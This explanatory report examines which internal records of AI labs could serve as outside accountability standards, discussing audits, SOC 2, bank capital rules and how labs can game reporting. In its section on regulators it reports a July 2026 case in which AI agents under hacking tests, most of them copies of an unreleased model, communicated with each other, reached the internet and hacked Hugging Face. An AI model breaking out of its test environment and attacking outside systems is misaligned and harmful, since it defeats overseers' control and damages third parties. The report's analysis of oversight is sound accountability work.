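# Which Internal Engineering Practices of AI Labs Could Serve as External Accountability Standards

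## What AI labs record and who outside relies on it

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, keep many records of their own work, including test results, lists of changes, measurements from trial releases and accounts of what went wrong. Most of these records serve the engineers who produce them. An internal practice is a routine that a lab's engineers follow for their own purposes and that leaves a record. An accountability standard is a published set of requirements against which outsiders can judge what a lab did. Accountants and standards bodies have based such standards for data security and quality management partly on routines that companies already had.

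Five kinds of record are the most likely candidates in AI: evaluation dashboards, model and system cards, change records, canary results and postmortems. Labs produce each at a particular point in a model's life, and following a single update is the easiest way to see when.

### One update from training to release

In a hypothetical example, a lab runs a chat assistant with millions of users, and a team there wants to update the assistant to give shorter answers. The steps in this example follow what real companies have described. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an especially detailed description, published after the company had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

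The team starts with a model that the lab has already trained on a large body of text, and trains it further to change its behaviour. It first shows the model good example answers. Then it has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the team now adds one for brevity. At OpenAI, engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. The combination can have effects they did not expect. In its early assessment of the flattering update, the company said that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model too flattering.

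A change record is an entry, usually in the software that tracks every version, showing what a team wants to alter and why, who reviewed it, which tests ran, when it went live and how to reverse it. The engineer who proposes the change writes most of the record, and the tools add times and version numbers. Reviewers read it to decide whether to approve the change. When complaints come in, engineers on duty use it to decide what to undo, which is hard. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. In it, the company admitted that it had lacked a clear way to connect users' complaints to its recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, and its engineers did not at first link them to a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers.

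The candidate then goes through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Automated jobs run the tests and post the scores to an evaluation dashboard, a regularly updated display of results across models and versions that an evaluation team maintains. Researchers use it to steer the training, and the managers responsible for the launch use it to decide whether the candidate goes any further. Some scores carry more weight in that decision than others. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its safety evaluations could block a launch and mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements) had served more to track progress. An outsider who saw two scores side by side could not tell which one could block a release. Staff also talk to the model, and their impressions may never reach a dashboard. Some of OpenAI's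 expert testers thought the flattering update felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

For a large launch, safety and policy staff work with the researchers on a model card or system card, a document that describes the uses, test results and limits of a model or the product around it and is released alongside it. The card is the only one of the five records intended for outsiders from the start, and they use it to decide whether to use the model and for what. Smaller updates may get a few lines in the release notes. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. It later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. The invented update, which only shortens answers, gets one line in the release notes and no card.

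The lab next tries the update on real users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for engineers who run large online services, defines a canary deployment as releasing a change to part of the service for a limited time and evaluating it there before going on. If a fault makes 20 percent of the new version's requests fail, and only 5 percent of traffic goes to that version, then 1 percent of all requests fail. Monitoring software compares the part of the service with the change to the part without it and records the canary result. Release engineers read the result and decide whether to widen the release, pause it or roll it back. (Google's engineers call the unchanged part "the control", a word that auditors use for something quite different.) In the example, the lab sends 1 percent of traffic to the updated version for two days. Error rates and response times hold steady, users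 rate the short answers a little higher, and the lab releases the update to everyone.

Suppose that a week later pharmacists complain that the shorter answers leave out warnings about medicines that people should not take together. The lab withdraws the update, and the engineers who handled the problem write a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines this as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to limit it, its causes and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat. Other engineers read it to avoid the same mistake, and managers use it to decide which repairs to fund and which release rules to change. OpenAI published a similar account after withdrawing an update of its own. It rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap late that Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the older version, which took about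 24 hours. The company also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Labs publish few accounts this full, and Anthropic said in its own postmortem that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure.

### Control, criteria and evidence

Auditors would describe the update in terms of controls, criteria and evidence. A control is a step built into a process to prevent or catch a failure. In this example, the control is that a reviewer from outside the team must approve any update before it goes beyond 1 percent of traffic. Criteria are the stated requirements used to judge controls or claims. Here the reviewer must confirm that no score for coding, mathematics or safety has fallen by more than one point. Evidence is whatever allows another person to verify this later. In this case, it is the entry in the change record with the reviewer's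 name, the time of approval, the exact model version and the scores the reviewer saw.

The drug warnings disappeared in the update because no criterion mentioned them. An auditor would still find the update in order, since it was approved before release, the scores had held, and the version numbers match.

In two real cases, a lab ran the checks it had, but they did not cover the fault. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, that capped most final answers at 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop, and it removed the instruction four days after release. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. Anyone outside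 a lab who wants to rely on such a record therefore needs to examine the criteria at least as closely as whether the control ran. Anthropic later changed both, committing to run a broad suite of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and building tools that make those changes easier to review and audit.

### Four routes out of the lab

In voluntary publication, a lab chooses what to release and when, as Anthropic did with its postmortems. In a confidential filing, a lab sends a regulator material that the public cannot see. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of models, and the state's public records law does not cover those summaries (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI legislation, 2025). In an attestation, an independent accountant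 signs an opinion on whether a company's claim about itself meets set criteria. In a certification, an outside body certifies that an organisation meets a standard.

Publication and filing both disclose a record to a new reader without establishing that it is accurate or complete. Attestation and certification add the judgement of someone who has examined the record, but the reader may see little of the record itself. In the case of the drug warnings, a patient could learn what had happened from a postmortem, if the lab chose to publish one. An attestation could confirm that a reviewer approved every update that year, including the faulty one, and a lab could hold a valid certificate even though its risk management process had just failed to catch the fault.

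Legislators can also make publication compulsory, and with model cards they have begun to.

### The outside readers

*Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) is a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on technology policy. It lists the public, consumers, customers, workers, regulators, shareholders "and others" as people who need reliable information about AI systems. The report argues that disclosures should fit their audiences, which may require several documents at different levels of detail.

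When an AI assistant changes, its users need very little information, but they need it promptly. Someone who asked it about two medicines, for example, needs to know that it changed and what it now does badly. OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and few of them will read a long technical system card.

A business customer, such as a pharmacy chain that uses the model in its own app, needs notice before the change and a version number to test against. Afterwards it needs to know whether the fault affected its own requests, which can depend on where it buys the model. One fault that Anthropic described affected 16 percent of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, but the peak on Amazon's Bedrock platform was 0.18 percent. Some customers also answer to their own regulators. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As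 Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* describes a New York regulator's warning to banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models can be a reason to update their cybersecurity risk assessments.

Insurers that cover the pharmacy chain or the lab need to know how often incidents happen. A count of all incidents over several years, using the same definition of an incident at every lab, would help them set premiums far more than one candid postmortem. Investors want to know whether a failure could drive away the lab's customers or bring lawsuits, and whether its executives' statements about safety are true.

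Regulators need to know whether a lab has followed the rules, and they need information about unreleased models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that labs often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. It cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A card published only when a model goes on sale comes too late for a case like that. Governments can also test models themselves. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported agreements that let US officials test models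 from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The public includes people who never chose to use the product but may still be harmed by it. The public needs to know how serious the dangers are and whether anyone competent and independent has assessed them, and will mostly learn this from journalists, researchers and other intermediaries.

Governments have begun to write rules for parts of this. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a transparency law for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Companies can voluntarily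 sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the White House accord of September 2026, six US companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31.

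Those auditors will mostly find records that engineers made for one another. Such records tend to be honest because an engineer who sets a canary threshold too loosely may be the one who gets called at night. But a lab that expects customers, regulators or a court to read its postmortems has a reason to write fewer of them, and a lab whose dashboard affects its sales has a reason to choose tests that it passes. This is gaming, which means improving the reported result without improving what the report describes. Which of these records could outsiders still rely on once the labs know that outsiders are reading them?

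## What makes a practice fit to be a standard, and how standards are gamed

The case for building accountability standards on internal practices starts from a difference in purpose. Engineers need accurate records to do their work, while a document that a lab writes for outsiders has done its job once the outsiders are satisfied. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Labs already keep these records.
2. Engineers write them for use and not for show.
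3. A lab that falsified them would damage its own engineering.
4. Outsiders can therefore trust them more than documents that the lab writes for outsiders.

The records may be patchy, but the conclusion is only that they are better than what outsiders have now, which is mostly what labs choose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, observes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

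### Testing the premises

Large labs mostly have the records already. OpenAI and Anthropic could both give dates for the changes behind their public failures. Existing records also include entries made before anyone announced an audit, which a new form could not provide. But two labs that both count incidents may define them differently. One may include every outage longer than a minute, and the other only outages that customers noticed. A standard based on existing records would avoid the work of creating new ones, but labs would still need to agree on definitions.

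Courts have long relied on the idea that people keep better records when they need them. American courts normally exclude written statements made outside the courtroom, because the other side cannot question the writer, but they make an exception for business records. The drafters' notes to the federal rules of evidence (GovInfo, 2013) list what makes these records unusually reliable: systematic checking, habits of precision from regular entries, the business's own experience of relying on them, and an employee's duty to be accurate. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, a section of a legal treatise, traces the exception to self-interest, since most businesses "cannot operate for long without accurate records".

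The exception may not cover a record made for use in litigation, a limit that matters for AI labs. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a company official and a state commission representative interviewed a train driver two days after a collision at a road crossing, and he signed a statement. After he died, the railroad's trustees offered the statement in their defence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because, in the summary of the rule's drafters, he had made it for "use in litigating, not railroading". A lower court had called it "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". A dissenting judge on that court argued that the same reasoning would exclude almost any grocer's account book. The drafters chose to admit routine records unless the source or circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy.

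By this reasoning, a lab's change record is like the grocer's book, and so is a postmortem of a small outage that engineers write for another team. A postmortem of a public scandal, written with lawyers reading the drafts, is more like the train driver's statement, even if it has the same headings. Some courts have accepted accident reports required by statute because the writer had a purpose other than the lawsuit. This mildly supports relying on compulsory incident reports, though less so when the regulator who receives them can also fine the lab.

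A false record hurts a lab's engineering only when someone's next task depends on it. If a change record gives the wrong model version, the engineer on duty will restore the wrong one and soon find out. But if a reviewer approves a change without reading it, the release software works as well as before. The same is largely true of a risk label that is too low or a vague account of a cause. Even when a false record does hurt the lab, the manager who gains from a clean report may never have to repair the system using bad information.

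Bank regulators have already built rules on internal records. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. The international rules known as Basel II let banks with permission use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate their capital requirement, and a lower estimate of risk meant a lower requirement. As a safeguard, regulators required the ratings to play an "essential role" in the bank's own decisions about credit and risk, and would not accept ratings produced only to qualify for the scheme (Basel Committee, *The IRB Use Test*, 2006).

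Banks underreported risk despite the safeguard. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), a study of individual loans in Germany, found that they did so systematically, and more where they had more to gain. An earlier version by Behn and colleagues found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. A bank that predicted a default rate of 2 percent, for example, would have seen 2.5 to 3 percent.

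The German result is the best evidence against the argument for internal records. However, banks could use somewhat different estimates for their own purposes if they documented the differences, which gave them some leeway. Estimating the risk of default also requires judgement, unlike recording a release date. The result is therefore more of a concern for anyone relying on a lab's own risk ratings than for someone relying on its timestamps.

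Regulators later narrowed what they would accept. Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB* reported a plan to restrict internal ratings where banks could not model the risk reliably. Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity* examines the extra capital requirements that supervisors also impose on banks with flawed models. But regulators still allow internal ratings, and the Bank for International Settlements still covers the use test in its guidance in *Credit risk* (2026).

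### What happens once outsiders read the record

The main objection to the argument is that it describes records as they are when only engineers read them, and they may change once outsiders use them as a standard. The general problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted in 2018, Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen.

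Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975, in a paper reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark and based it on only limited observations. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

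Goodhart also noticed that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. A government that has announced a safety accord with six AI companies could have the same reason to welcome clean audit reports without examining them closely.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the problem before Goodhart did, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law, which covers both the indicator and the processes it monitors. The more weight people give to a quantitative indicator in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

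One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that police solved. Under pressure to raise it, some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which made the figure less accurate. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, and a researcher who studied the practice believed many of those confessions were false. So the pressure damaged the justice system as well as its statistics. Similarly, engineers at an AI lab who know that a postmortem could lose the company a contract may leave out what they suspect, and the next team then repeats the mistake.

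Campbell also compared Chicago's census with its elections. People trusted the census more, even though officials guarded the vote count far more elaborately. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while until recently little had depended on the census. Little yet depends on most lab records either.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from its goal, only one of which requires someone to work against the regulator. The regressional effect, for example, comes from random error. Suppose a lab's measured score equals its true quality plus luck. Choosing the lab with the highest score then selects for luck as well as quality. If quality and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally across labs, a lab that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average.

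An extremal effect occurs when a pattern that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A change reviewed for thirty minutes has probably been read more closely than one reviewed for two minutes, but a change that takes three days may just have waited in a queue. Causal effects result from the regulator's intervention. Careful teams may happen to write long postmortems, but once a regulator requires ten pages from everyone, length is no longer a sign of care.

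Adversarial effects come from people pursuing their own aims. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Penalties for dishonesty can discourage adversarial effects, but they don't correct for luck or for a regulator's badly chosen measure.

### Five ways of gaming

A lab can do most of what follows without writing down anything false.

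A lab can game a standard by narrowing the scope of its report, meaning the systems, sites, models and period it covers. Suppose a lab reports that it reviewed every change to its public chatbot this year, but leaves out the research models that only its staff use. The statement is true, but such a report would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They recommend auditing the whole company, including its internal use of models.

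A lab can game a percentage by choosing what counts in the denominator. Suppose it makes 10 risky changes in a quarter and reviews 6 of them, a review rate of 60 percent. If it adds 90 trivial changes, such as spelling corrections in help pages, and reviews them all, the rate rises to 96 percent, but the same 4 risky changes have still gone out without review.

The obvious remedy is to report risky changes separately, but that gives the lab a reason to relabel them. If it calls the 4 unreviewed changes minor, it can report that it reviewed 100 percent of risky changes (6 of 6). A published definition of "risky" would help if an auditor also samples the changes labelled minor and checks the labels.

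Selecting results means doing the work but publishing only the flattering part. A lab with eight serious incidents in a year might publish postmortems of only the two it fixed within an hour. Both could be accurate, and readers would still overestimate how quickly the lab fixes incidents. Labs can do the same with test scores.

An even easier way to game a standard is to not look for problems. A lab that never tests whether shorter answers omit drug warnings can truthfully state that it knows of no such fault, and an auditor who reads every file will find nothing withheld. The notes to the evidence rules, as published by GovInfo, address a similar difficulty with missing entries. They explain that the absence of an entry is good evidence that something did not happen if the record would ordinarily mention it. A lab's claim to have had no incidents is therefore weak evidence unless the lab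 explains how it searched, including which tests it ran and how many conversations it sampled.

If a lab keeps a second set of records for outsiders, the case for using internal practices as standards fails, because outsiders are reading a document written for them and labelled as internal. Engineers might work out the cause of a failure in a private chat, then file a postmortem for the auditors that blames "a configuration error". This can happen without anyone planning it, for instance if lawyers advise staff to discuss sensitive faults by phone. The Basel Committee banned ratings made only for the regulator to guard against the same problem. An auditor can test for it by checking whether engineers open the filed version when a similar fault comes back.

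### Four questions for judging a practice

Four questions follow from the premises and from the ways of gaming them:

- Does the lab need the record for its own decisions?
- Can an outsider check it against a source that the lab does not control?
- What is the cheapest way to look good without being good?
- What is lost by disclosing it?

Outsiders should ask whether the lab itself needs the exact item they will be shown. In the review example, the release software may require an approval before each risky change goes out, and engineers may consult that approval when something breaks. Nobody in the lab needs to know that the overall rate is 96 percent. The lab therefore has some reason of its own to keep the individual approvals accurate but none to keep the percentage meaningful, so an auditor would do better to ask for the approvals.

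The German banks show that need is not enough without an outside check. Behn and colleagues could detect underreporting because borrowers eventually paid or defaulted, whatever the banks had predicted. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalents are a customer's logs of the answers it received, a cloud provider's records, and tests that a government runs itself. If a customer's logs show that the assistant began to answer differently on March 3, an auditor can look for a matching change record. This also catches missing entries, which an auditor cannot find by starting from the lab's own list. Models used only by the lab's staff leave far fewer records outside the lab.

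Campbell described a school experiment in Texarkana that was to pay contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator found out. The contractors argued in their defense that the agreed goal had been better scores on that test.

An auditor has to compare the effort a dishonest lab would need to look good with the effort of doing the job. The overall review rate is a poor measure because a lab could raise it by reviewing ninety spelling corrections, which might take an afternoon, while skipping four risky changes that might take weeks to review properly. A customer's logs make deception harder because the lab would have to explain away evidence it could not edit. Every record can be gamed, but a record is promising if the easiest way to game it takes nearly as much effort as honest work.

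Disclosure can expose a lab's secrets or make its engineers less candid. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and point out that developers already withhold some information about chemical and biological threats because it could help people misuse the models. They propose giving auditors access under strict terms and publishing a summary. This protects the secrets, but engineers may still be less candid because the auditor is an outsider. The loss of candour is likely to be greatest in records where engineers have to explain something, such as postmortems, and smallest in those that software fills in automatically.

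### Early standards and fixed costs

Adopting standards too early could cause problems even if no lab gamed them. If a standard named a particular test and every new model passed it within a year, labs would keep running the test because auditors ask for the result, and staff would have less time for tests that could still find problems. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise or lag behind changes in the industry", and warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The supply of auditors was also a problem when the US telecommunications agency NTIA published *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability. The data and AI company Databricks told the agency that the audit ecosystem was not mature enough for mandatory outside audits. Illinois has since decided to require them.

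Defenders of early standards can reply that a standard can require a lab to record which model version it released, who approved it and what criteria the approver used, without prescribing a method, so that the tests can change. Internal practices suit this approach because engineers replace a method when it stops working for them. Brundage and colleagues add that audit findings should carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. But a lab free to choose its tests can choose easy ones. A reasonable compromise is to fix the parts of a record that change slowly, such as versions, dates and approvals, and to let labs change their tests if they publish the reason and run the old and new tests side by side for a while. The lab would keep its discretion, but outsiders could see when it had used it.

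The other worry is that audits would burden small companies more, because some of the cost is the same for a company of any size. A $2 million audit would take 4 percent of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 million and 0.01 percent at one that brings in $20 billion. NTIA noted that demand for capable, strictly independent auditors could exceed supply, which could raise the price further. There is a precedent in banking, where Behn and colleagues found that large banks benefited from the model-based rules at the expense of smaller ones.

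Records that a lab already keeps should be cheaper to audit than records it must create, although a small lab may keep fewer of them. Brundage and colleagues argue that having no audits is also unfair, because a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. They therefore want wide participation, which is hard to reconcile with exempting small companies. They define frontier AI as systems whose capabilities are no more than a year behind the best, and a company with modest revenue could build one. They propose varying the depth of the audit, with a basic level for frontier developers in general and a more demanding one for the few closest to the state of the art.

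## SOC 2 and the report it replaced

For almost two decades, until 2011, American accountants used a standard called SAS 70 to examine service companies' internal controls for outside readers. Large businesses now expect one of its successors, SOC 2, from almost any company that sells them software. Under both, the examined company designs its own controls, as an AI lab would if outsiders came to rely on its records.

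### SAS 70

A company that uses an outside payroll firm has to put that firm's figures into its own accounts, and its auditor has to know whether they are right. The checks on those figures take place at the payroll firm, so if it has 500 customers, 500 auditors would have to visit it. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body, issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which let one auditor examine the firm's controls and write a report for all the others. SAS 70 applied only to controls that mattered for the customers' financial reports, according to ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), a column for IT auditors.

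The payroll firm's managers chose which controls the auditor would test, and the rules did not allow the auditor to choose them. If the managers overlooked an important control, the report omitted it. This did limited harm as long as the report's reader was another auditor, who knew which controls mattered to the customer's accounts and could ask about any that were missing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on public companies' financial controls. ISACA's *Synthesizing SAS 70 Audits and PMI Project Management Process Groups* says section 404 of the act made SAS 70 reports more important. Meanwhile, data centres and other providers found that prospective customers worried mostly about security, and their salespeople began offering the reports to reassure them. A hospital that had outsourced its pharmacy might ask for one as assurance about patients' privacy, which the standard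 did not cover.

TaoSecurity's blog post *Thoughts on SAS 70 and Other Standards* (2006) quotes an article in which consultants complained that companies treated SAS 70 as "a security rubber stamp". One consultant knew of companies that put the reports away and never read them. ESJ's *Security* (2010) quotes Becky Sharpe, who ran a company that administers scholarships. She looked for vendors that could offer SAS 70 compliance because her clients had asked whether her data centre was compliant. She said that being able to tell a client's executives that it was compliant would "check a lot of items off their list".

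That summer, the research firm Gartner criticized vendors for calling themselves "SAS 70 certified". In a press release that ESJ quoted, its analyst Jay Heiser said that these vendors were showing "either ignorance or deception", since SAS 70 was only a guideline for preparing an auditor's report. The auditor had confirmed only that the vendor performed the controls it had paid the auditor to evaluate. Gartner still thought that an examination over a period gave a very high degree of assurance about those controls.

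Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 SAS 70 audits, replied in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* that the people who misused SAS 70 reports were at fault. He considered the free choice of controls a strength because it let auditors cover businesses that no standard checklist would fit. A data-centre company told him that it designed its controls around its own customers, and that well-known standards might specify controls that did not suit them.

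This defence is fair for an expert reader. But someone choosing between two data centres could not tell from their SAS 70 reports which was safer, because one auditor might have tested the door locks and the other the backups.

### Three reports in place of one

The AICPA issued new standards in 2010 and introduced three Service Organization Control (SOC) reports in 2011. SOC 1 kept the original purpose of informing customers' auditors about controls that affect the accounts. SOC 2 covers one or more of five subjects: security, availability (whether the service is up when promised), processing integrity (whether the service handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 covers the same subjects in a short report that anyone may read.

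For SOC 2, the AICPA wrote common criteria and left each company to design controls that meet them. One company might restrict access to its servers with fingerprint readers and another with passwords and one-time codes, and both auditors would apply the same requirement. Much of this predated SOC 2. ISACA notes that the AICPA's Trust Services criteria incorporated an older scheme for judging the reliability of computer systems. The main addition was a written statement in which managers vouch for the description of their system and for its controls, so that they are accountable for the claims in the report.

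In February 2013 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit coalition whose members included Google, Microsoft and several large accounting firms, endorsed the version of SOC 2 that covers a period of time. The alliance thought it would probably meet the needs of most users of cloud services if auditors added the criteria in the alliance's own security framework. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Cloud Security Alliance endorses AICPA SOC report* (2013), the alliance favored the report because its criteria could change as technology changed and because its layout, which was close to that of SAS 70, would help the market accept it. The alliance was not a disinterested judge, since the AICPA was an affiliate member and had worked closely with it on the position paper.

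Customers' purchasing departments probably did more than the endorsement to spread SOC 2. Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* describes how large buyers added SOC 2 to their supplier questionnaires, while software from companies such as Vanta and Drata automated much of the work and made the report easier for start-ups to obtain. Once nearly every supplier had a report, it no longer distinguished one from another, and many companies aimed only to pass. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, had criticised misplaced trust in SAS 70 in 2010 and saw the same pattern with SOC 2.

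### How an engagement runs

An AI lab could put the control from the earlier example through a SOC 2 engagement. That control requires a reviewer from outside the team to approve any update before it goes beyond 1 percent of traffic. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011), by an accountant who chaired an AICPA task force on the subject, describes the stages of an engagement.

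The lab's managers first choose which services the report covers, which of the five subjects it addresses, and whether it will be Type 1 or Type 2. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the managers have described the system accurately as of a given date, and whether its controls would meet the criteria if they operated. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and it lists the auditor's tests and their results. The managers also choose the period. According to the article, SOC 2 had no generally accepted minimum, but the period had to be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion.

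The managers then write the description, which covers the controls and the people, software, procedures and data behind the service. They sign an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls suit the criteria and, for Type 2, operated effectively throughout the period. They also confirm to the auditor in writing that they have supplied complete information. The auditor gives an opinion on these claims, which is why accountants call the work attestation.

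Next, the auditor compares the controls with the criteria. One of the security criteria requires, in essence, that a company authorise, test and approve changes to its systems. For each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus that a company and its auditor may consider, but the company can meet the criterion without satisfying every point. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* highlights a point from 2022, under which nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. The lab's control fits this point because the reviewer comes from another team.

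Suppose the lab wants a Type 2 report for January to June, during which it released 400 updates. The auditor first checks the design by reading the rule, watching a reviewer handle an update, and asking an engineer to try to release one without approval in a test copy of the system. The next task is to get a complete list of updates. The auditor takes it from the software that directs users' traffic, because an update that skipped review may have no change record at all. From that list the auditor draws 25 updates at random and checks four things about each:

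- The reviewer did not belong to the team that made the update.
- The approval came before the update passed 1 percent of traffic.
- The version that the reviewer approved is the version that users got.
- The reviewer had the required test scores at the time.

Suppose 24 of 25 updates pass, but a reviewer approved the other one three hours after its full release. The auditor asks why. If the lab's description includes an emergency rule that allows approval within a day, and this was an emergency, the control worked as described. Otherwise the auditor reports the late approval as an exception, meaning that the control did not work as described, and the managers may add an explanation at the end of the report.

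The auditor still has to decide whether the lab met the criterion. One late approval in 25 might not prevent a clean opinion, particularly if the auditor tests a larger sample and finds no others. If the failures are serious, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the controls except for a stated problem, or an adverse one, which rejects them. A reader who checks only whether the opinion is clean will miss exceptions that the auditor found and judged tolerable.

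Sampling can also miss failures. If 20 of the 400 updates had gone out without approval, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 73 percent of the time. If only 4 had, it would include at least one about 23 percent of the time. A sample can show that failures are uncommon, but a single unreviewed update to a popular chatbot can reach millions of people. An auditor of an AI lab should examine every major release and sample the small ones. Where software has logged the approval and release times, a script can compare them for all 400 updates.

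The auditor and the company restrict a SOC 2 report to specified kinds of reader, such as customers and regulators, because people who do not understand the system and its controls may misread it. A company can publish a SOC 3 report on its website. That report contains the managers' assertion, a short description and the auditor's opinion, but not the detailed tests, and Journal of Accountancy warned that in many cases it would not give users enough information. SAS 70 had no public version, so large companies posted the full report as a seal of approval.

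The provider still sets the system's boundary and chooses the auditor. Zeltser argues that this gives companies a reason to leave out their weakest processes and time the period to miss a bad stretch. He adds that the AICPA has catalogued common faults in SOC examinations and requires peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' work, to look at them. He knew of no firm that had been disciplined for a lax examination.

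### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of fabricating the audits it was supposed to help its customers pass. The writer worked for one of those customers and drew on reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet (Deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million. Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

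The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions, in some cases before the customer had described its system, and that audit firms then signed them. If this is true, there was no independent examination. Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and alleged that nearly all came from a single template. One sentence, about software that scans devices, appeared in 493 of them. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor's conclusion was that a control on security incidents could not be tested because no incidents had been reported, and the same word was missing from the sentence each time. All 259 also recorded that no customer had left and that staff roles had not changed significantly.

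Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive told customers that the claim about generated reports was false. On March 20 the company published a longer reply. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve argued that most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls taken from accepted standards, so reports will overlap. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and finalising their own material.

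This is a reasonable explanation for the repeated sentence, since hundreds of start-ups that buy the same software will describe their controls in similar words. It explains the identical test results less well, because those should differ between companies. Among those results, the lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence than the lack of lost customers. Assuming the companies are independent, if each had a 99 percent chance of getting through its period without a reported incident, all 259 would do so about 7 percent of the time. If each had a 90 percent chance of keeping every customer, the odds against all 259 doing so would be about 700 billion to one.

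These remain allegations. Many of the leaked files were drafts, so the figures can't establish what the auditors finally signed. Deepdelver compared some drafts with the published versions and reported that only the signature differed.

Honest auditors also report when they could not test a control because nothing triggered it. A lab that had no incidents in a quarter could get a clean Type 2 report even though no one had seen its incident process work. An auditor could avoid this by having the lab run a drill, such as planting a known fault in a test copy of the assistant and measuring how long staff take to find it and restore the old version.

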